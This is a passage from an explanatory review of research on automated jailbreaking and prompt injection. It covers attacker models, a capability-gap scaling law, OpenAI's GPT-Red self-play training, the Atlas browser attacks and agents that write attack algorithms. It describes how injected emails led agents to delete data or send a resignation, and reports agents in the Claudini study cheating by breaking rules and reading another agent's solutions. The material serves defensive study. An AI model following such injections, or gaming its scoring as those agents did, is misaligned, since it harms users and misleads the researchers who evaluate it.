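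### A defence that repeats the rules

Hagendorff and colleagues also tested a simple defence. They added a fixed instruction to the end of every message the target received, telling it to refuse firmly if any earlier message had requested, encouraged or escalated harmful behaviour. The attacker couldn't remove the instruction. This defence is suited to countering attacks that escalate gradually.

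With DeepSeek-R1 attacking on ten randomly chosen requests, five of 900 messages produced a top-scoring reply. The average score fell from 1.84 to 0.86, and the average of the highest scores fell from 4.02 to 2.55, a large improvement for a defence that needs no retraining. But the five top-scoring replies could have come from anywhere between one and five of the ten requests, so the success rate by the headline measure could be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent.

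The researchers did not measure how much the defence reduces helpfulness. The reduction could be considerable, because the instruction applies to the whole conversation. For example, if a novelist asks one doubtful question about a poisoning, the model might then refuse to discuss the rest of the plot. Nobody revised the attack to get around the defence, either. DeepSeek-R1 could react to refusals, but its instructions were the same as before. The prompt-injection defences that Nasr and colleagues tested failed against attacks adapted to them, which is a reason not to rely on the figure of five in 900.

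The paper also mentions having additional models check each answer before the user sees it, but calls the delay impractical and the computing costs substantial. Anthropic uses separate classifiers with Fable 5, which suggests that at least one developer can afford a version of this.

### The "alignment regression" claim

The researchers argue more broadly that successive generations of more capable models may weaken safety overall, because people can use the reasoning of newer models to break the safety training of older ones. They call this *alignment regression*. The name is slightly confusing, because it refers to attackers getting stronger, not to any model's own safety training getting worse.

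The mechanism could plausibly affect any model that stays in use after better attackers appear. It is most worrying for open-weight models, because people can keep running downloaded copies for years and the developer can't recall them. A company that serves its models only through its own website can retire an old one or add new filters.

But the experiment can't show a trend across generations, because it tested one set of attackers once. To demonstrate a regression, researchers would need to run several generations of attackers against the same set of older targets to see whether attackers are improving, and against targets of their own generation to see whether defenders are keeping up.

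Results within the experiment don't follow release order either. Qwen3 came out after DeepSeek-R1 but was a far worse attacker. Claude 4 Sonnet, one of the newest targets, was the hardest to jailbreak, but Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, was harder to jailbreak than the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer's effort on safety training may have mattered more than how recent or capable the model was.

### Tests on newer models

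All nine targets are now several generations old. Three studies from 2026 tested newer models, but they aren't replications, because none let an unmodified reasoning model plan and run the whole conversation.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a small pilot, is the closest in design to the Hagendorff study. The attacker was a Llama 3.1 model that Owiredu-Ashley had trained further to write attacks without refusing. It held one conversation of up to ten rounds with each target (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) on each of five harmful requests. As in the Hagendorff study, the targets saw the full conversation and the attacker saw only their replies.

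Four of the 15 conversations (27 per cent) succeeded, two with Claude and one with each of the other targets. These four covered three of the five requests, so the measure behind the 97 per cent figure would give 60 per cent. Fifteen conversations are too few to tell us much about how safe these models are, but the gap between 27 and 60 per cent shows how much the choice of measure can change a result.

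Three of the four successes came on the attacker's first message and the other on its second, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need ten turns to wear a target down. Similarly, the more permissive targets in the preprint by Hagendorff and colleagues often gave very harmful answers within the first few turns. Owiredu-Ashley also found that the attacker still refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini. The attacker loses a round each time it refuses, which makes the target look safer than it is.

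A much larger study is Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco used open-weight Qwen models with their refusals removed to attack three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Franco ran two methods in full against all three targets. The first was a small version of TAP with three rounds of branching search, and the second rewrote the request once as a persuasive message, without feedback. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judges from different companies agreed.

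| Target | TAP | One persuasive message | Attempts that drew any reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 3.0% | 91% |
| Fable 5 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 56% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 7.6% | 76% |

These rates are far below the 60 per cent that TAP achieved against Claude 3 Opus in Mehrotra and colleagues' experiments. Better safety training probably explains only part of the drop, because the search here was smaller and the judging stricter. Each rate covers one attacker and one target, which makes it easier to interpret than a figure that pools 36 pairs.

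Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three models and the easiest to jailbreak. It was vulnerable mainly to persuasion, the approach that Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers relied on. Among attempts that drew a reply, the persuasive message worked 9.5 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1 but only 0.7 per cent against Fable 5. The rates for TAP were much closer, at 12.1 and 9.7 per cent. Fable 5's advantage against TAP therefore came largely from not answering at all, which still prevents a harmful answer.

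The comparison is flawed as evidence on alignment regression because the attacker changed as well as the target. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models, using a newer Qwen model as the attacker. Either a stronger attacker or a weaker target would raise the success rate. The attacker can't account for everything, because TAP's success on child-safety requests fell by nearly half between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would separate the two explanations, but Franco had not done this.

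*SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest success rate on recent models. With only one attempt at each request, its attacker succeeded on an average of 59.6 per cent of HarmBench requests against GPT-oss-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This is strong evidence that conversation can still jailbreak some 2026 models, and repeated tries can't have inflated the figure. But Feng and colleagues trained the attacker specifically to jailbreak other models and to recognize when it had succeeded, so the result doesn't show how well an ordinary reasoning model would do with only written instructions.

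## Does a more capable attacker always win?

Franco could not tell whether Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak than Fable 5 because it was a weaker target or because it faced a stronger attacker. One way to separate these explanations is to test many attackers against many targets. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) did this with over 600 pairs of models, including those added in a February 2026 revision. More capable models were better attackers, but success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Success depended mostly on how much more capable the attacker was than its target, though some targets were far harder to jailbreak than their capability would suggest.

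### The experiment

The models came from several families and varied widely in size and ability. The researchers used 50 harmful requests from HarmBench and four attack methods that imitate human red-teamers. An attacker had up to 25 tries at each request and needed to succeed only once.

Before the experiment, the researchers removed the attackers' safety training, because a capable model that refused to write attacks would have looked like a weak attacker. The results show how well a model can attack once it no longer refuses. They apply best to open-weight models, which anyone can alter, and less to commercial models that still have their safety training.

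Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, including physics, law and psychology. Most questions have ten answer options, so random guessing gives a score of about 10 per cent.

### The capability gap

Subtracting one exam score from the other would be misleading near the top of the scale, where a few points can reflect a large difference in ability. A model that improves from 85 to 90 per cent has eliminated a third of its errors, while one that improves from 50 to 60 per cent has eliminated only a fifth. The researchers therefore converted each score to a *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

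logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A model that answers 80 per cent of the questions correctly has odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of ln 4, or about 1.39. A score of 50 per cent has a logit of 0, and lower scores have negative logits. Going from 85 to 90 per cent raises the logit by 0.46, slightly more than the 0.41 gained by going from 50 to 60 per cent.

The *capability gap* is the difference between the two models' logits:

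gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

It is positive when the attacker is more capable. The researchers then looked at how success depends on the gap. Their median fit is:

logit(success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If the attacker and target have equal capability scores, the gap is 0, so the logit of success is −0.79. This corresponds to odds of about 0.45 to 1, which means the attacker succeeds on only 31 per cent of the requests, even with 25 tries at each.

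Suppose an attacker that scores 0.62 faces a target that scores 0.85. Their logits are 0.490 and 1.735, so the gap is −1.245. Multiplying by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives −2.94, which converts to a success rate of about 5 per cent, or two or three of the 50 requests. If the two models swap roles, the gap is +1.245 and the success rate is about 80 per cent, or 40 requests.

An attacker needs a gap of about 0.46 between the log-odds of its score and the target's to succeed on half of the requests. If the target scores 0.85, the attacker needs to score about 0.90.

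### What makes a model a good attacker

An attacker's scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro predicted its success better than its STEM scores did. Perhaps this is because jailbreaking depends on persuasion, and a model that knows more psychology is better at persuading. This would fit the conversations Hagendorff and colleagues recorded, in which the attackers relied heavily on flattery and rapport. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that developers need to measure and control their models' ability to persuade and manipulate.

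But the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Psychology exam questions test a model's knowledge of the subject rather than its ability to use that knowledge on anyone. Models that do well in one subject also tend to do well in others, so the effect of any single subject is hard to isolate. A direct test would measure each attacker's persuasiveness separately and check whether it predicts attack success better than exam scores do.

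A more capable judge was better at choosing the most promising of the attacker's prompts, but it did not raise the success rate over 25 tries. The researchers counted a request as a success if any of the 25 prompts worked, whether or not the judge had recognized the right one. A good judge is therefore more valuable to an attacker who can send only one message to the real target.

### Where the curve fails

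The equation describes a typical target, and some targets differ greatly from it. Early Llama models resisted attackers much more capable than themselves, and Llama 2 had also resisted PAIR in Chao and colleagues' tests. A model doesn't need to be very capable to refuse, so one that refuses nearly everything suspicious will resist even a highly capable attacker, although it will probably also refuse many innocent requests.

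The capability gap between attacker and target does not fully explain how often attacks succeed. In the experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues, the same four attackers got DeepSeek-V3 to give top-scoring answers to 90 per cent of requests, but Claude 4 Sonnet did so for only 3 per cent. For the capability gap alone to explain that difference, the two targets would need MMLU-Pro scores about as far apart as 40 and 95 per cent, and their real abilities were much closer. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted successes differently, but the mismatch is too large for that to explain.

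A model's size is an even poorer guide to its resistance than its exam score. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tests 32 models, ranging from 3 billion to 235 billion parameters, against 56 jailbreak techniques and other attacks. One of the three safest was GPT-OSS-20B, which has only about 20 billion parameters. The other two were the larger GPT-OSS-120B and a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

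All three are reasoning models, and their safety comes from their reasoning and self-reflection, according to the study. If that is right, reasoning helps defenders as well as attackers. But OpenAI made two of the three, so its safety training could be the cause instead.

The study also found that *distillation*, which trains one model on the outputs of another, may weaken safety training. Other training after the first stage might too. Either could make a model better at exams but easier to jailbreak, whereas the curve predicts that a more capable target will be harder to jailbreak.

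Specialized training can also make an attacker much better than one would expect from its MMLU-Pro score. The attacker that Feng and colleagues trained succeeded on 59.6 per cent of requests against recent models, with one attempt at each. According to the curve, an ordinary attacker would need a score of about 0.92 and 25 tries to do as well against a target that scores 0.85. MMLU-Pro has no questions on jailbreaking, so an attacker can get much better at it without its score changing.

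### Results on 2026 models

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* offers a partial check on current systems. Its attackers were open-weight Qwen models of about 30 billion parameters, presumably less capable than the Anthropic models they attacked. TAP, the branching search, succeeded on 5.0 to 8.8 per cent of requests, depending on the target. These results roughly fit Panfilov and colleagues' equation for a moderately weaker attacker, which gives about 8 per cent when the attacker scores 0.78 and the target 0.90. The support is weak because Franco's search and judging also differed from those of Panfilov and colleagues.

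The variation between topics is harder to reconcile with the curve. Franco combined the results for TAP and the single persuasive message, and compared 55 narrower kinds of request. The same attacker succeeded on 21.9 per cent of requests about developing software exploits when the target was Opus 4.8, and on none when it was Fable 5. But Fable 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on misinformation, where attacks on it succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time. If Fable 5 were simply the more capable model, it should have done better on every topic.

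The order of the two targets reverses, so a single capability score for each model can't explain both results. More likely, each model's safety training covers some subjects better than others. For an attacker who wants one particular answer, a target's overall score therefore matters less than how well its developer trained it to refuse requests on that subject.

The attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 on 45.6 per cent of requests about psychological manipulation, the highest rate for any combination of topic and target. Their overall success rate was 8.2 per cent against Fable 5.1, 5.8 per cent against Opus 4.8 and 2.7 per cent against Fable 5. The ranking of Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 depends on how many of the five judges must vote that an answer is harmful. Franco required four votes, but Opus 4.8 becomes the easier target if two are enough.

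### Patience as a substitute for skill

A 5 per cent success rate over 25 tries can rise if the attacker keeps trying. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) tested about 10,000 tries per request with *Best-of-N*, an established method that sends randomly varied copies of a request until one works. The method needs no attacker model, so it has no "capability" in Panfilov and colleagues' sense, yet it succeeded on most of 400 harmful requests against mid-sized open-weight models.

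Some requests never worked within that limit. Success also did not grow according to a fixed power law, the kind of formula researchers usually use to extrapolate from a few tries to many. A developer therefore can't test a model 25 times per request and reliably calculate what 10,000 tries would achieve.

The experiment did not include the strongest commercial models, partly because their terms of service prohibit such attacks. Franco's results suggest that crude methods do much worse against those models. Six fixed ways of disguising a request, such as encoding its text, succeeded in at most 0.17 per cent of about 47,000 attempts on each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. But each disguise was tried only once per request, so these results don't rule out success after thousands of tries.

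### What a success against a strong model is worth

A capable target may be harder to jailbreak, but it can also give a more dangerous answer when a jailbreak works. This would matter less if jailbreaking made models much worse at the task. For example, a target that has to decode a disguised request might have trouble answering the question.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured how much performance several Claude models lost on five benchmarks when jailbroken. Under almost every jailbreak, more capable models lost no larger a share of their performance than weaker ones. With jailbreaks based on role-play or prompt injection, the loss fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Sonnet 4, and stayed below 10 per cent for models more capable than Sonnet 4. Jailbreaks that use complex ciphers caused much larger losses in weak models, and these losses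 shrank more gradually as capability increased. Opus 4.5 could decode some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

The success rate alone can therefore be a misleading measure of danger. Suppose an attacker gets 80 per cent of the answers it wants from a weak model and 5 per cent from a strong one. If a request is beyond the weak model's ability, that model's answers are useless to the attacker, and only the strong model's 5 per cent may matter. For a simple request, the attacker has no reason to use the strong model.

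### Will human red-teamers lose their effect?

Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve, because people's abilities stay about the same while the targets get more capable. Hagendorff and colleagues' forecast of "alignment regression" sounds like the opposite, because they expect better models to increasingly undermine other models' safety training.

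The two views are compatible because one assumes a fixed attacker and the other assumes a fixed target. The table applies Panfilov and colleagues' equation to both cases. In each row, one model has the score shown and the other scores 0.85.

| Score | Success of an attacker at 0.85 against a target with this score | Success of an attacker with this score against a target at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 80% | 5% |
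| 0.85 | 31% | 31% |
| 0.90 | 17% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 79% |

The middle column matches the forecast for human red-teamers, whose success falls as the targets improve. The right-hand column represents an old model that stays in use unchanged. The success rate against it rises from 5 to 79 per cent as attackers improve. Panfilov, Hagendorff and their colleagues therefore agree that new models endanger older ones.

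They differ on whether safety declines overall. If attackers and targets improve at the same rate, the gap between models of the same generation stays at zero and the success rate stays at 31 per cent. On this view, each new generation starts out about as safe as the last and becomes less safe as newer attackers appear. Safety would decline overall only if something else changed, such as developers putting less effort into safety training.

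The forecast about people is more speculative than the curve. The attackers in the experiment were models imitating human red-teamers, and an exam in 14 subjects is an odd way to measure a person's skill at jailbreaking. A good red-teamer might fail the physics and law questions and still be better at jailbreaking than a model that passes them. People also learn from one another and can use models as tools, so their ability isn't fixed and can grow as models improve. An early example of such tool use is Shah and colleagues' version of persona modulation, in which a person edits a model's attacks.

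Skilled people still did better than automated attacks in Nasr and colleagues' 2025 competition, but that doesn't refute a forecast about future models. A better test would have the same people attack several generations of models, with the same requests and time limit. If the forecast is right, people working alone should do steadily worse, while people helped by a current model should decline more slowly or not at all.

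The two groups' proposed remedies would also work differently. Hagendorff and colleagues want developers to train models to resist being used as jailbreak agents. This could help with commercial models, but Panfilov and colleagues had already removed their attackers' safety training, and others can do the same to any open-weight model. Limiting a model's ability to persuade would be harder to undo, because there would be less ability to unlock. But the same ability probably helps a model teach, negotiate and write well, so developers may be reluctant to limit it.

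## What happens when attackers are trained or invent their own methods?

Feng and colleagues' results suggest that training can make a model a much better attacker without making it more capable in general. OpenAI has trained attacker models on a very large scale. Other researchers have had AI agents write new attack software. A developer that finds attacks in these ways can train its models to resist them before anyone else tries them. Criminals could use the same tools, so whoever builds one has to decide whether to release it.

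### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model that specializes in prompt injection. OpenAI distinguishes two forms. An *indirect* injection arrives in material that a model reads through a tool, like the maple-syrup advertisement hidden on the pancake page. In a *direct* injection, the user writes a message meant to override instructions that should take priority, such as the developer's. Direct injections resemble jailbreaks, but the result need not be dangerous. For example, a shop's chatbot might reveal a discount code it was told to keep secret.

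OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the training method as *self-play*, in which models improve by competing with one another. The scenario for each contest specifies what GPT-Red can control and what counts as a successful attack.

Suppose a librarian asks an assistant to summarize the day's email. The scenario lets GPT-Red write the body of one message, and the attack succeeds if the assistant deletes the reading group's calendar. The assistant is a *defender*, OpenAI's name for a target model in training. If the defender reads the inbox and deletes the calendar, GPT-Red gets a reward, a number that the training program uses to make the same behaviour more likely. If the defender leaves the calendar alone and summarizes the email, the defender gets the reward. The program then adjusts both models and repeats the exercise.

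The defender earns its reward only if it finishes its task. Otherwise it could learn to ignore all email, which would be safe but useless. GPT-Red earns its reward only if it causes a failure that fits the scenario's definition, so an odd or clumsy summary doesn't count.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red and many different defenders at the same time. As the defenders improved, attacks that used to work stopped earning rewards, so GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied ones. An attacker trained against a fixed target, by contrast, can keep repeating the first trick that works.

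Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red*, the technical paper on the system, that the training used computing power on the same scale as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. They call it the largest documented safety training run for a language model.

### Tests on unfamiliar targets

GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. But it had trained against some of OpenAI's models, so tests in new situations are more informative.

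OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from a public competition on indirect prompt injection, and GPT-Red and human red-teamers separately attacked GPT-5.1 in them. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 per cent of the scenarios and the humans in 13 per cent. Nine months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had observed that skilled people still routinely outdid automated methods.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret because a scenario seems to count as a success if any attempt works, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts each side made. GPT-Red may have won partly by trying more often. If so, the comparison is a poor measure of skill per attempt, but a real attacker would have the same advantage.

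OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on Vendy, an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on, where it could see which actions each attack caused. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

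The stakes were small, but the attacks carried over from the simulation to a working system, even though GPT-Red had only partial information about that system's underlying model and software. The test covered only one agent, though, and an outsider would often have to build the simulation without the owner's help.

In a third test, GPT-Red attacked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which was running on a small model called GPT-5.4 mini. In each of ten new scenarios, GPT-Red tried to make Codex send sensitive data to an outsider. OpenAI gave the same task to GPT-5.5, with written instructions but no special training. GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios and generated less text. GPT-5.5 was a very capable model, so this is fairly good evidence that the training helped, although there were only ten scenarios.

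GPT-Red has also found self-replicating prompt injections, a threat new to OpenAI's training. OpenAI disclosed the finding in September (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In simulations, agents that read certain injections copied them into their own emails and files, where other agents could read them. OpenAI compared this to a computer worm. It saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models against the behaviour.

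### Resisting a familiar attacker

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used it to write injections for training its GPT-5.6 models. In later tests, only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections worked against GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 84 per cent is a share of scenarios, for indirect injections against GPT-5.1, while the 0.05 per cent is a share of individual attempts, for direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are therefore not a before-and-after comparison.

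Indirect injections also remain much more successful than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the success rates that OpenAI added to its safety documentation in August, which are 3.77 per cent for Sol and 3.32 and 2.94 per cent for the other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. Sol's rate is about 75 times its rate for direct injections, and indirect injections are the kind that threaten an agent reading a stranger's web page. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* notes that a rate of 3.8 per cent lets many attacks through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If the attempts were independent, 25 at that rate would give an attacker a 62 per cent chance of at least one success.

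GPT-5.6 had trained on the same attacker's work, so the 0.05 per cent is limited evidence of how well it would resist other attackers. The model may have learned a real defence that works against this attacker even in unfamiliar settings, but a different attacker might succeed more often.

OpenAI measured the attack success rate in environments that it had kept out of training, so GPT-5.6 Sol can't simply have memorized particular emails and web pages. However, the test did not include a different attacker. A person or model with another style of attack might succeed much more often than one time in 2,000.

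OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update on new versions of the models, reports a test using known injections against connectors, which link a model to outside services. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of them, but so had GPT-5.5 Instant, so the test is too easy to show what the new training against injections added. In the update's jailbreak test, where attackers adapt over a conversation, the new models did about as well as their recent predecessors. Training against injections may therefore do little to help models resist jailbreaks, although OpenAI was still revising the jailbreak test and regards its results as only a rough guide.

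A more demanding test would be to train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and measure its success again. Wallace and colleagues expect to do something like this, because they think each more robust model will help train a stronger attacker, which will help make the next model more robust. If the stronger attacker soon broke GPT-5.6 Sol, the low rate would mostly reflect familiarity with the old attacker. Continued failure after long training would be much better evidence of real robustness.

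OpenAI did check whether the model looked safer because it did less, which is a common problem. A model that refuses every doubtful email, for example, is hard to attack but not very useful. OpenAI found that the model did no worse in tests of general ability and unnecessary refusals.

### Teaching an attacker variety

The variety of an attacker's attacks limits how well a target can prepare by training on them. Reinforcement learning makes variety difficult to get because it tends to settle on whatever works first. Perez and colleagues ran into this in 2022, when most of their trained attacker's questions came to contain the word "invisible".

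In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) built an attacker in two steps. First, a language model produced thousands of different goals for the attacker, each with its own yes-or-no question for judging success. Then they trained the attacker to reach those goals. It made several attempts at each goal and received a higher reward for attempts unlike its earlier ones.

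The reward multiplied four scores:

reward = success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

The similarity score applied only to the first attempt at a goal, where it kept the attacker close to an example written for that goal. These examples were varied. The difference score applied to every later attempt. The researchers penalized length because an attacker can make two messages look different by padding them.

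Multiplying the scores keeps the attacker from neglecting any of them. Suppose one attempt scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference, and another scores 0.5 for both. Their averages are the same, but their products are 0.09 and 0.25, so the second attempt gets almost three times the reward.

Measuring the difference between messages was hard because two messages on unrelated topics can use exactly the same trick. The researchers represented each message as a list of numbers, removed the part that reflected its goal, and compared the rest, which they took to be style.

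They tested the attackers on GPT-4 Turbo. In the table, success means an automated filter flagged the target's answer as unsafe, and a variety score near 0 means the attacks were almost identical in style.

| Attacker | Success | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|
| Given an example, no training | 1% | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.05 |
| Trained with separate goals and examples | 89% | 0.31 |
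| Also rewarded for differences in style | 79% | 0.48 |

The last attacker was somewhat less successful than the others but much more varied. Its success rate fell from 79 per cent to about 3 per cent when the researchers counted only answers that met its assigned goal. The attacker had mostly learned to draw out any answer that would set off the filter.

The reward probably encouraged this. The researchers multiplied the four main scores, but the success score was an average of the filter's verdict and the answer to the goal's own question. An attacker could therefore get half of the success score by satisfying the filter alone. The problem did not arise with indirect injections, where the goal's question was the only measure of success. There the full method succeeded 35 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the untrained attacker, and kept most of the variety.

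Beutel and colleagues warned more generally that a trained attacker may find weaknesses in its judge instead of its target. This is a reason for GPT-Red's scenarios to define success by what an agent does, because checking whether a calendar still exists is easier than judging whether a paragraph is harmful.

### Rehearsing attacks on a browser

Researchers next attacked agents that take many actions. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described an attacker trained against the agent in Atlas, a web browser that can click, type and send email for its user.

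While planning an injection, this attacker could send a draft to a simulator, which ran the browser agent on it and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker could revise and retest the draft several times before submitting a final version. The record is far more useful than a pass or fail result because it can show the step at which the agent began treating the draft as suspicious. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, which gives OpenAI an advantage over them.

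In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. According to OpenAI, the attacker could also steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and used strategies that had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports.

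OpenAI trained a new version of the browser agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also used the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model. GPT-Red's training shortened this cycle by having the attacker and defenders learn at the same time.

OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Experts quoted in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), a Fortune article, said the risks are inherent in such browsers. An agent that reads and acts on the open web will encounter text written by people who want to misuse it.

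### Agents that write attack algorithms

GPT-Red and the Atlas attacker write attacks themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents instead wrote algorithms that search for attacks. Like GCG, these algorithms look for strings of characters that change a model's behaviour, and they require access to the target's parameters.

The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding tool. The researchers gave it the code and results of 33 published methods, along with a program that scored new methods under a fixed computing budget. The agent read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, ran it and studied the score before writing the next. It ran about 100 experiments and needed human help only if it got stuck or began to cheat.

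The score, called the *loss*, measures how far an algorithm is from forcing a model to produce a chosen output. It falls as the model becomes more likely to produce that output and reaches zero when the output is certain.

In the main experiment, the chosen outputs were harmless strings of ten random *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. The researchers used random strings because these have no meaning to exploit, so an algorithm can do well only by searching better. The agent worked on three small open-weight models, switching to another when progress stalled.

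The researchers then tested the best algorithm on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Meta's Llama hardened against prompt injection. It succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best earlier method succeeded on 82 per cent, even after the researchers had used standard software to tune its settings. The agent had developed the algorithm on unrelated models and for a different task, so the algorithm can't have been tailored to quirks of Meta-SecAlign.

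An attack succeeded in this test if it made the model output one chosen word instead of following the user's instruction. Forcing that output is a real failure of the hardening, but it is much easier than steering an agent through a theft. The algorithm worked on a new model, but each attack needed its own search using that model's parameters, and the result did not rely on strings found on earlier models.

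A second experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best algorithm got the classifier to pass 80 per cent of the requests, compared with 48 per cent for the best published method. An earlier, independent run had reached 75 per cent with a very different algorithm, so the result doesn't depend on one particular algorithm. An attacker who gets past such a filter still has to get an answer from the model behind it.

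### How much did the agents invent?

Most of the progress in *Claudini* came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stuck search moving again, such as randomly changing part of the string and continuing from there. The researchers saw no fundamentally new kind of algorithm.

Adjusting settings alone can't explain the results. The researchers ran the tuning software for 100 trials on each of 25 published methods. The agent had beaten the best of those 2,500 trials by its sixth experiment, and its final loss was about a tenth as large. Recombining known parts evidently helped a lot, perhaps because few people had tried to combine 33 methods systematically.

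The agents relied heavily on that collection. With only GCG to start from, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had all the methods. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 6.03 and 1.06. The agents still had internet access in these tests, and Claude found another published method online. The researchers think part of the limit lies in their setup, which made an agent run a whole attack to test any idea, whereas a human researcher can check a hunch halfway through.

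The agents also cheated. Late in one run, after it had stopped finding real improvements, Claude began using longer strings than the rules allowed and starting each search from its previous best answer. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that it could include the required output in the string it started from. In another run, it found that a Claude agent was using the same computers, read that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

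Tests on new material exposed most of the false progress. Claude's rule-breaking lowered its score in development but did not help on unseen requests, and GPT-5.5's shortcut did worse than the tuned older methods against Meta-SecAlign. Without separate tests, anyone running such a loop could easily mistake this kind of cheating for a discovery.

Two other projects had agents design attacks larger in scope than a single search algorithm. *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) produces whole attack systems, comparable to PAIR or TAP. In each generation, GPT-5 writes several candidate systems. The one that does best in a quick test joins an archive, which GPT-5 consults when writing the next generation. The system also passes on a record of prompts that have failed or succeeded.

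*Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoSynth, a system that divides an attack among several agents. One studies the target and proposes a strategy, a second writes a program to carry it out, and a third runs the program and handles the conversation. If the attack fails, a coordinator decides whether to change the strategy or rewrite the program.

| Project | What the agents write | Access to the target | Success rate | Best earlier method in the same test |
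|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudini | A search algorithm | Parameters | 100% (Meta-SecAlign-70B) | 82% |
| AgenticRed | A complete attack system | Queries only | 96% (Llama 2 7B) | 60% |
| EvoSynth | Programs that produce attacks | Queries only | 85.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 52.5% |

The three projects used different targets and judges, so only the last two columns within each row can be compared with each other. AgenticRed's successes were often weak. Yuan and colleagues scored the answers it got from Llama 2 with a second judge, which gives partial credit for quality, and the average was 0.58 out of 1. AgenticRed's systems carried over to commercial models, including GPT-5.1, where they succeeded on every request. But their success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 60 per cent, below the 68 per cent of an existing method, X-Teaming.

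EvoSynth's success rate averaged 95.9 per cent across seven targets, with up to 180 queries per request. In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues measured X-Teaming at 88.5 per cent against a version of GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues had measured it at only 25.2 per cent against GPT-5, with fewer exchanges and stricter judging. EvoSynth's rates might fall similarly under those conditions, although its large lead over X-Teaming on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be harder to attribute to the test conditions.

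Chen and colleagues say that EvoSynth invents new methods, and they have some evidence. Its prompts varied more than X-Teaming's, and its average success rate fell to 68.1 per cent when they replaced the program-writing agent with something simpler. The drop shows that writing programs helps, but varied and effective programs can still use familiar ideas.

AgenticRed's results are closer to those of *Claudini*. When Yuan and colleagues removed the better of the two systems in the starting archive, progress stopped after the second generation. The designer also kept reusing published techniques, two of which appeared in all ten generations of one run. The researchers conclude that such agents still depend on human insight. For now, the agents seem best at thoroughly exploiting existing human ideas, which is enough to break defences that withstood each published method separately.

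### Whether to release an attacker

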